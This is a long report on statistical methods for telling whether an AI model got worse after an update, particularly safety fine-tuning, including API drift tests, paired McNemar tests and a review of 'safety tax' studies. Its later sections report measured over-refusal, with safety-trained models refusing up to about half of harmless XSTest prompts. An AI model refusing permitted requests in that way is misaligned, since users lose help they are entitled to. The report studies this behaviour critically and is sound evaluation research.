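A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so two different replies to one prompt don't show that the model changed. The tester needs a two-sample test, which checks whether replies from the two versions differ more from each other than replies from the same version do. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for people who use a model through an API, the interface by which a program sends prompts to a model on someone else's computers. Companies that rent out such access might alter the model without telling users, for example by quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely to save money).

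The test scores each pair of replies to the same prompt by the number of positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

distance = average similarity among the old replies + average similarity among the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new replies.

If nothing has changed, the distance between the two sets of replies should be close to zero. To see how large it could get by chance, the tester can repeatedly pool the replies, split them at random and recalculate the distance. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text), at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

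The test also detects fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 samples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time. The prompts all came from Wikipedia, yet the test also worked on the model trained on code. Safety fine-tuning would probably also change how a model continues an encyclopedia article, whether or not it did any harm.

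Newer tests need far fewer queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest sampling temperature, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The tester finds these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers.

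Chauvin and colleagues tried this on slightly altered models. With five prompts and three replies to each, a model fine-tuned for a single step looked more likely to have changed than an unchanged one about 87% of the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that detects equally small changes, but it needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. For one of these, the provider's changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one.

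*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to pick an item, such as a number, letter or color, from a short list. Models pick some items more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. The test sends five such prompts to an endpoint 50 times each and compares the counts with stored replies from the genuine model. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

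All these tests need a reference to compare the model against. If the weights are public, the tester can run an authentic copy, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). For a closed chatbot, an outsider may have only replies saved before the update. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from drift behind an unchanged model name. An unannounced safety update would usually count as drift.

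Testing repeatedly for drift produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 69% chance of at least one false alarm in 23 days, if the days are independent. Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, which are running totals of evidence. If the model has not changed, a suitably built total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it.

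### Why a detected change is not yet a decline

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something different from the Llama weights Meta had released. They also compared the distances between versions with the gaps in their scores on HumanEval, a programming test. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gaps (R² = 0.392). Some versions were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both were bad. In one pair, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. The distance also has no direction, so a model that had improved could be as far from the original as one that had got worse.

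A test can report a change when the model itself hasn't changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and concludes that differences in serving software can produce false results. It also found that the test of Gao and colleagues had less than 20% power to detect quantization in smaller models, much lower than in the original simulations. *KBF* (2026) similarly criticizes the test's sensitivity. It instead compares answers generated with randomness turned off, which flip far less often when only the serving setup changes.

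Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings sent with a request could also trigger their test. They acknowledge that it can't distinguish a different model from an added search tool, for example. If a chatbot fails such a test after a safety update, the only change may be a new system prompt, and its answers may be no worse.

A tester can focus a two-sample test on quality by changing which answers count as similar. Gao and colleagues note that if the test compares only whether each answer is correct, it will detect only differences in accuracy. It will then miss most other changes, which helps if the tester wants to know whether the model got worse.

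### Comparing scores question by question

In the example from the start of the report, a company's model falls from 80% to 77% on a mathematics test. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.8 points. A drop of at least 3 points would occur by chance about 5% of the time (p ≈ 0.05), which many readers would call inconclusive.

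But both versions answered the same questions, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show how much this helps. They work at Amazon and wanted to know whether making a model cheaper to run had also made it less accurate. Their test starts by sorting the questions into a two-by-two table. In the company's case it might look like this:

| | Newer version right | Newer version wrong |
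|---|---|---|
| Older version right | 735 | 65 |
| Older version wrong | 35 | 165 |

The 900 questions on which the two versions agree don't show which one is better. The other 100 are flips, with 65 losses and 35 gains. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of 65 or more losses would then be about 0.002, so the same scores that gave an inconclusive result now provide strong evidence of a decline.

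This is an exact, one-sided version of a test Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities rather than an approximation, and one-sided because it tests only for declines. The tester should choose the direction before seeing the scores. A company that would have been equally willing to announce an improvement should double the p-value, which here would still be below 0.004.

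The test requires only the text of the answers and a way to mark them, but every question's marks must be available, so published averages aren't enough. The scores of 80% and 77% could come from 30 losses and no gains, for which p is about one in a billion, or from 230 losses and 200 gains, for which p is about 0.08. If a developer publishes question-by-question results, outsiders can calculate p without access to either model.

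Average scores can be enough to show that a model got worse when the drop is large compared with the number of mistakes. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of Huang and colleagues' model from 91.6% to 87.4% on MATH500, which has 500 questions. If each version answered each question once, at most 63 answers went from right to wrong and at most 42 went from wrong to right. Those maximums give a p-value of about 0.03, and fewer changes with the same drop in score would give a lower one.

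### How small a drop the test can find

A test's power depends on the size of the true drop, the number of questions and the share of questions that flip. Kübler and colleagues give an approximation for a test at the 5% level:

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − d × √(N / f)),

where d is the true drop in accuracy, N the number of questions, f the share that flip, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1,000 questions and a true drop of 3 points, the test detects the drop about 91% of the time if 10% of answers flip, but only about 68% of the time if 20% do. Extra flips in both directions add noise and leave the net loss the same.

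Small drops need very large tests. The same formula gives the number of questions required for an 80% chance of detection:

| True drop | Questions needed if 10% flip | Questions needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 690 | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 0.3 points | 69,000 | 137,000 |

With 1,000 questions and 10% flips, the company would miss a true 1-point drop about three times in four, so it couldn't cite a non-significant result as evidence that safety training had done no harm. It would instead need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

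Guessing also produces flips. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) estimates how many to expect on a multiple-choice test, assuming that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. If the company's questions had four options each, about 15 of the 65 losses and 15 of the 35 gains would come from guessing. These cancel out on average, so they don't bias the comparison, but they make a real loss harder to detect.

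Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of the questions came out the same way every time. Removing those cut the test by about half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a heavily compressed version of the model produced. This shortcut looks risky for safety-tuned models because it would remove questions that the older version always answers correctly and the newer one always refuses, even though those are clear losses.

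### Run-to-run noise and small declines

Some answers flip even when the model has not changed and randomness is turned off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

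Kübler and colleagues measured the effect by running Llama-3.1 8B on six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions. They repeated the run once unchanged, then tried different serving software, a single processor instead of eight, and an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped, although none should have. In the unchanged rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were in the mathematics benchmark, probably because a long written solution can diverge at many points. Gains and losses were nearly balanced, and the paired test correctly flagged none of the four runs.

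The noise is much larger when the model picks its words at random. In the MMLU-Pro runs, Kübler and colleagues added just enough randomness to flip about 20% of the answers each time. A company that tested its model under those conditions could lose as much statistical power as in the example above from this noise alone. It can check by running the older version twice and counting the flips.

Asking every question several times also reduces the noise, but counting the repeats as new questions overstates the evidence. If ten runs each gave the same 65 losses and 35 gains, adding them up would give 650 losses and 350 gains. The p-value would fall below one in a billion billion, even though the repeats added no new information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's scores on each question and take the difference. They then reverse the sign of each difference at random, many times,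 and count how often the total loss is at least as large as the real one.

Most of the experiments involved quantized models. One version of the 8B model stored its running record of the text less precisely, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points: 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong (losses) and 1,042 from wrong to right (gains). Pooling all the questions gave a p-value of about 0.00002. Another quantized version flipped almost as many answers (8.7%, compared with 9.0%) but had slightly more gains than losses. A rule that raised an alarm whenever more than 5% of answers flipped would have flagged both versions, so the balance of gains and losses is more useful than the number of flips for judging whether a model got worse.

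Kübler and colleagues say that their method can detect accuracy drops of about 0.3 percentage points. Their evidence comes from one of four compressed versions of Llama-3.3 70B. Out of 20,282 questions, this version got 453 wrong that the original model got right, and 395 right that the original got wrong, a net drop of 0.29 points. Their three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. This is rather weak evidence of a decline, especially as the researchers had three chances to find one. By their own power formula, a test with this many questions would miss a true drop of 0.29 points about a third of the time.

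### Combining several benchmarks

Developers usually evaluate a model on many benchmarks, and running a separate statistical test on each makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent benchmarks and a 5% threshold for each, a model that hadn't got worse at anything would still have a 64% chance of being flagged as worse on at least one. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to reach a single conclusion from all the benchmarks.

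The pooled method adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and runs the paired test once. It gives every question the same weight, so a large benchmark counts for more than a small one. In simulations, it had the most power when the model had become slightly worse at everything. It can easily miss damage to one subject, because losses and gains on the unaffected benchmarks obscure it.

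The largest-drop method looks for damage concentrated in one or a few benchmarks. For each benchmark, it takes the answers that flipped between right and wrong and calculates how many standard errors the share that went from right to wrong lies above one half. It keeps the highest figure across all benchmarks. It then simulates the flips as fair coin tosses, thousands of times, and records how often the highest simulated figure is at least as large as the real one. Using the highest figure from each simulation accounts for the number of benchmarks tested.

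Fisher's method first finds a p-value for each benchmark and then adds them up on a logarithmic scale:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T).

If nothing has got worse, X approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom, where T is the number of benchmarks. Several mildly suspicious results can therefore add up to a significant one. In the simulations, this method's power was between that of the other two methods, whether the damage was widespread or confined to one benchmark.

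The three methods can disagree. For one lightly quantized version of the 8B model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the other two each gave about 0.01. The most lopsided result came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. This might be real damage to one kind of knowledge, but the evidence is only 21 changed answers. Kübler and colleagues propose raising an alarm if any of the three methods gives p below 0.05. In theory this could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, although the rate in their simulations was lower.

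For safety training, the largest-drop method seems worth using alongside the pooled one, since refusals may affect chemistry far more than algebra. But its result, like that of Fisher's method, depends on how the tester groups the questions. The tester should fix the groups before seeing the answers, because someone who can keep splitting "science" into smaller topics afterward will eventually find one that got worse.

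### Applying the tests to safety training

Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models. The arithmetic of the paired test is the same for safety-tuned models, but the test may have less power, because fine-tuning could flip more answers than light compression does. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models' answers to many questions switched back and forth between right and wrong over eight checkpoints of further training. If safety training flips 20% of answers rather than 10%, detecting the same drop takes twice as many questions.

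When more answers flip, a steady average can also hide larger losses. Harmon and colleagues object to treating facts as interchangeable, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and good responses) and found that losses were highest in culture and general knowledge, while gains were concentrated in mathematics. A model that lost 100 history answers and gained 100 in algebra would pass the pooled test, but whether it had got worse would depend on what its users needed.

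A significance test also doesn't show what caused a drop. In Kübler and colleagues' study, a compressed version of the 70B model fell from 57% to 18%, one of the largest drops they found. They attributed it to a probable bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model with other software. When they limited OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000, its score fell by 7 points although its weights were the same.

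Refusals can produce a significant drop too, because the paired test counts them as wrong answers. In the earlier example, the newer model refused 40 questions, of which the older one had answered 10 correctly. Excluding those 40 questions removes 10 losses, which leaves 55 losses and 35 gains and raises the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.02. If the older model had answered 35 of the 40 correctly, only 30 losses would remain against the 35 gains, and refusals would account for the entire drop.

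Even if the model had refused nothing, other training between the two versions could explain the drop. To check, the company would need to run the same test on a control version fine-tuned on harmless examples.

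## Before-and-after experiments on reasoning and knowledge

### What a convincing experiment needs

To find out whether safety fine-tuning made a model worse at mathematics, a developer would ideally make two copies of the same checkpoint. It would train one on the safety data and the other, the control, on an equal amount of harmless data with the same settings. The effect of the safety data would then be

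control's score − safety-trained copy's score.

This can differ considerably from the drop people usually report, which is the original checkpoint's score minus the safety-trained copy's. Suppose again that the company's model fell from 80% to 77%. If the control scored 78%, further training alone would account for 2 points of the drop and the safety data for only 1. If the control scored 81%, the safety data would have lowered the score by 4 points, because harmless training would have raised it by 1.

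The developer should also repeat the training of both copies with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and other chance features of training. The paired test can show that one copy got worse, but not that the same recipe would make another copy worse. If three safety-trained copies scored 74%, 77% and 80%, and three controls scored 75%, 78% and 81%, the averages would differ by 1 point, while copies made in the same way would differ by up to 6. Finally, the developer should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

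One option for the harmless data, already mentioned for DirectRefusal, is harmless questions with equally short answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which studied why training on harmless data makes models less safe, used another. It kept the questions from two instruction datasets but replaced the human-written answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, one of the original models. Training on these answers reduced safety much less than training on the human-written ones, so most of the loss came from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. A study of mathematics scores could use the same control.

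Someone who sees only a model's text could judge such an experiment, because the measurements are all scores and refusals, but training the copies requires more access. Even researchers with that access tend to omit the control. None of the main comparisons described below includes a copy trained only on neutral data.

### Early measurements of the alignment tax

The first measurements tested the effect of a prompt more than the effect of training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) compared models with and without a long prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On programming tests, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of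 every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found a similar pattern after actual RLHF. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored the same as before when it contained some. This suggests that RLHF made existing abilities easier to bring out, since a few examples in the prompt had the same effect on the models before RLHF.

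*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the models that preceded ChatGPT, found that RLHF lowered scores on several public language tests, and that mixing in some of the original pre-training text during RLHF greatly reduced the losses. It added that such losses matter because developers might not adopt an alignment method that greatly reduces capability. Lin and colleagues (2024), whom *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* cites, studied a simpler remedy, which was to blend the weights from before and after alignment training.

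In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI compared a much larger model before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. This is good evidence against a large general loss in GPT-4, though not against losses in particular subjects.

All these studies trained models to be helpful as well as harmless, so none isolates the effect of safety training. Most also predate models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and much of the recent evidence for a large loss of capability comes from those models.

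### The safety tax experiment

Huang and colleagues gave the loss its current name and reported some of the most striking figures for it. They used three reasoning models: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. All three are versions of the same ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, trained to reason on different data. They then trained all of each model's weights for five passes over either 1,000 SafeChain examples or 1,000 DirectRefusal examples.

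They tested s1.1-32B on MATH500, GPQA's science questions, and AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They also gave the model 1,000 harmful questions and used a second model to classify its answers as harmful or harmless. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
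| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score by almost 31 points, to below that of the chat model it came from. Training on SafeChain lowered it by about 7 points. The drops on AIME24 are large but based on very few problems. The model solved 12 before safety training, 9 after SafeChain and 4 after DirectRefusal. The other two benchmarks have more problems, and scores on both fell by far too much after DirectRefusal to be due to chance.

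Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score from 49.49% to 41.41% and the DeepSeek model's from 55.56% to 54.55%, a difference of two questions out of 198.

LIMO-32B is the most informative of these cases. Its GPQA score fell 8 points after SafeChain training, but it didn't become safer. Its rate of harmful answers was 29.5% before the training and 30.5% after. If the GPQA drop is real, something about the training other than improved safety must have caused it, because safety didn't improve by this measure.

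Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model's loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so their style may have been familiar to it. They also note that its safety improved less than that of s1.1-32B, and conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one after the other.

The experiment's design does not support so strong a conclusion. Its main strength is that it compares each model before and after fine-tuning, but it has no neutral control, no repeated training runs and no separate count of refusals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

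### How much depends on the training recipe

Later studies found much smaller losses from similar amounts of safety data. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models on six kinds of safety data. Each set had 1,000 safe replies to harmful questions and 100 replies to harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies in the first three sets, with no special instructions for one, instructions to watch for risks for another, and stricter instructions not to waver for the third. In the next two sets, GPT-4o wrote short reasoning, either freely or by working through a checklist of harms. The last set used a fixed refusal with no reasoning.

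The table gives each model's average score on MATH500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench (166 programming problems). DeepSeek trained the first, second and fourth models on R1's output.

| Safety data | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 47.2 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| R1, no special instructions | 58.8 | 45.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| R1, told to watch for risks | 58.6 | 46.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
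| R1, stricter instructions | 58.9 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Short reasoning | 59.7 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Checklist reasoning | 57.4 | 45.3 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 58.4 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 |

When the safety data included reasoning, both of DeepSeek's Qwen models stayed within about 2 points of their original scores and became much safer. Before training, three kinds of harmful request (plain, persuasive and automatically refined) succeeded against each model 52% to 63% of the time on average. After training on the stricter replies, they succeeded less than 7% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with an unavoidable trade-off between safety and capability.

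Llama-8B is an exception. Its average fell with all six datasets, and by 5.3 points with the stricter replies. The six comparisons share one baseline, so a lucky result for the original model would make every version look worse. But luck probably doesn't explain all of a 5-point drop, so safety training may well have made this model somewhat less capable.

The fixed refusals did the most damage, but the subject affected differed between models. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500 but improved slightly at programming. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% at programming but lost less than 2 points on MATH500. A general loss of reasoning ability should have hurt both subjects in both models. It seems more likely that the models learned from the training examples to skip their reasoning, and did so inconsistently, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

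Short reasoning, by contrast, did little harm to most of the models, so brevity alone doesn't explain the losses. A fixed or missing chain of reasoning seems to do more harm than a short one that varies with the question.

The studies also differ in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates on the 7-billion-parameter model and recommend 0.000005. Higher rates markedly reduced its reasoning scores and made it easier to attack. Huang and colleagues used 0.00005, ten times the recommended rate, so some of their safety tax may be due to the high learning rate. A neutral control trained at the same rate would have helped to show how much.

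Restricting the changes to the weights can also preserve reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's original table of weights, W, untouched and trains a small addition to it:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A.

B and A are narrow tables, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. When r is 1, all the changes to a layer lie along a single direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such limit, disturbs weights that the model needs for reasoning.

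Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained two of DeepSeek's models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had greatly lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning scores. Full fine-tuning again lowered the scores. With LoRA at rank 1, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly but consistently lower than before, while the best versions of the 7-billion-parameter model beat the original model on every test. There were ten saved versions to choose from, so chance alone would raise the top score, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight replies to each question, which makes their scores steadier than most.

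A gentle fine-tuning method can also preserve reasoning because the model learns nothing from it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* fine-tuned the smaller s1.1-7B on the same DirectRefusal data, using a memory-saving form of LoRA and a lower learning rate. The average reasoning score hardly changed (57.8% before, 58.0% after), and the share of safe replies stayed at 38.3%. A study that reports no safety tax should therefore also show that the model became safer.

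### Safety or an unfamiliar style

The same paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax*, tests whether models lose reasoning ability because the safety data are written in a style unlike their own. Before safety fine-tuning, s1.1-7B rewrote the reasoning and answers in its own words. A filter replaced rewrites that were too long or commented on the task with the originals. The harmful questions stayed the same, and the replies still refused them.

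Rewriting made a large difference for two of the three datasets. The model averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge before any safety training.

| Dataset | After original examples | After rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 (detailed reasoning about safety policies) | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT (reasoning in three fixed steps) | 21.1% | 42.3% |

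The average share of safe replies fell by only about 3 points with the rewritten DirectRefusal examples and by less than half a point with the others. The refusals themselves therefore can't explain most of the loss from the original DirectRefusal data. An unfamiliar style can't easily explain all of the loss either, because rewriting STAR-1 recovered only about 3 of the 17 points lost, and every rewritten dataset left the model at least 9 points below where it started.

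Rewriting also changes more than the style. DirectRefusal attaches the same sentence of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", to every example. When a model puts this in its own words a thousand times, its replies will be more varied and probably longer, and either change could protect its reasoning. The experiment shows that how the safety data are written matters a great deal, but not which feature is responsible.

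The paper's scores may also be unstable. Two of its experiments appear to include the same condition, training on 600 original DirectRefusal examples, but the accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If the conditions were the same, repeated training runs can differ by more than the entire loss that some studies report. The models also had to fit their reasoning and answer together within 5,000 tokens. Perhaps because it often ran out of tokens, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro even before safety training, half the score of a related chat model that doesn't reason at length.

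Sun and colleagues took a different approach with SAVeR², which uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for safe reasoning and safe answers, and trains it on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time. At each step it calculates a gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r, which record how small changes to the weights affect each goal. If the two conflict, so that their product g_s · g_r is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

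g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] × g_r,

which removes the part that would work against reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small steps, this correction stops the safety updates from lowering the reasoning objective used in training. The proof doesn't cover skills that the reasoning data leave out.

In these experiments, the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge went from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. All three became much safer. Although the averages changed little, scores on some individual tests fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a loss equivalent to 10 of its 166 problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points, and the full DeepSeek-R1,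 with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3.

SAVeR² is useful to a developer who wants a safe model that can still reason, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The model also gets extra training in mathematics and programming, which could offset harm from the safety data. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 2.5 points on MATH500 and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench. They didn't compare the SAVeR² model with a copy trained only on the reasoning data. If that copy improved by 5 points while the SAVeR² model stayed level, the safety data would have lowered the score by 5 points, but the before-and-after scores would show no loss.

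Other papers also report small losses, including *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, whose method needs only 30 training prompts. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that its method had little effect on mathematics in tests that gave the models three attempts at each problem. The repeated attempts guard against unlucky answers, but they all come from one trained copy of each model, so they provide little evidence about whether a second training run would give the same result.

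The evidence suggests that capability loss depends more on the training recipe than on safety itself. Two models can learn to refuse equally well and lose very different amounts of reasoning ability, and LIMO-32B lost some reasoning ability without becoming safer. One experiment on honesty, described in the next section, even found lower capability scores when the safety data were left out. It is still too early to conclude that safety training itself causes no loss, given the losses in Llama-8B and the lack of neutral controls.

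### Refusals that count as wrong answers

Most scoring programs give a refusal zero, the same mark as a mistake. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that this mattered on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The standard test software began each reply for the model with a line announcing a Python script that solves the problem. They removed the line because it favoured the fully fine-tuned model, which would otherwise often refuse to write the code. The line also disadvantaged ordinary reasoning models by making them skip their reasoning.

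With the line in place, the fully fine-tuned model can look as capable as before, because the software has in effect started the answer for it. Without the line, its score falls, partly because it refuses some requests. The first score comes closer to measuring whether the model can still program, and the second measures whether a user who asks for a program will get one.

Refusals may have affected mathematics scores as well. *Mitigating Safety Tax* compared models' replies to MATH500 problems before and after safety training and found little overlap in wording. It attributes this to the safety-trained models repeating phrases from their training, such as "I should not answer this question". If they did so in reply to mathematics problems, refusals account for some of the drop from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH500, but the paper doesn't count them.

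Counting refusals separately from wrong answers can change how a drop in score is interpreted. Suppose a company gives both versions of a model a science test with 1,000 questions, and the score falls from 80% to 75%. The newer version refused 60 questions, mostly about toxins and explosives. The older version had answered 50 of those correctly, which accounts for the whole five-point drop.

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
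|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, all 1,000 questions | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Newer version, all 1,000 questions | 750 | 190 | 60 |
| Older version, the 940 that both answered | 750 | 190 | – |
| Newer version, the same 940 | 750 | 190 | – |

Each version scored 79.8% on the questions that both answered, so the 5-point drop disappears when only those are counted. The newer version may still have lost some ability, because nobody knows how it would have done on the other 60. The change could be anything from a 5-point fall, if it would have got them all wrong, to a 1-point rise, if it would have got them all right. The company could narrow this range by rewording the 60 questions so that they no longer look dangerous. If the newer version then got 48 right, almost as many as the older version's 50, the company could fairly conclude that most of the ability was still there. People who ask the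 questions in the usual way would still not get the 50 correct answers that the older version gave.

Refusals are harder to count when they look like attempts to answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user asking what the "f word" is in Spanish. Before safety training, s1.1-32B reasoned at length and arrived at the correct word. After training on SafeChain, it replied that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with "f". They suggest that this may reflect weaker reasoning, but it could also be a learned way of avoiding the word. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count this reply as an honest attempt.

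### Over-refusal tests and blocked requests

Over-refusal tests directly measure unnecessary refusals. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, published in 2024, contains 80,000 machine-written prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 especially difficult ones. OKTest and FalseReject also test for over-refusal.

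Even a small amount of safety training can have a large effect on these tests. In *Mitigating Safety Tax*, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts at first, and about half of them after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples. Training on ten examples had almost the same effect. After training on R1-ACT's full dataset, which includes harmless requests, the model refused 19% of the prompts, but it refused 56% after training on ten examples that were all harmful.

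Adding harmless examples to the safety training data greatly reduces refusals of harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts when they trained it on safety data alone, and no more than 12% when they added 100 harmless examples. However, those examples came from XSTest, and the test used the remaining 150 harmless prompts from the same collection. Because the model was trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts, it might refuse other kinds of harmless prompts more often.

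SAVeR² shows why a claim to have removed the safety tax needs an over-refusal test. Across XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, the original model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts. The SAVeR² model refused 22.3%, and 47.7% when Sun and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the training. Its reasoning scores were almost unchanged, so those scores alone would not have revealed the extra refusals.

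Over-refusal tests can't replace a count of refusals on the capability test, because they use prompts chosen to look dangerous and few algebra problems do. A model might refuse half the prompts in XSTest but no algebra problems, in which case refusals can't explain a lower algebra score.

Commercial products complicate the scoring further, because a separate filter may block a question before the model answers it. A leaderboard can count the blocked question as wrong, leave it out, or pass it to another model. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, labels some of its entries "with fallback", which normally means that a substitute is used when the first choice is unavailable. In the science example, suppose a filter had blocked the 60 questions and a second model could answer 45 of them correctly. The product would score 75.0% if blocked questions counted as wrong, 79.8% if they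 were left out, and 79.5% if the second model answered them.

A score with fallback measures what customers can expect from the whole product, but it is a poor measure of how safety training changed the main model, because a different model gave some of the correct answers. Comparing it with an older model's score without fallback could hide a real loss, and the reverse comparison could suggest a loss that didn't happen. To separate the effects of training from those of fallback, an outsider would need to know which model answered each question and which requests the safeguards blocked.

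## Before-and-after experiments on honesty

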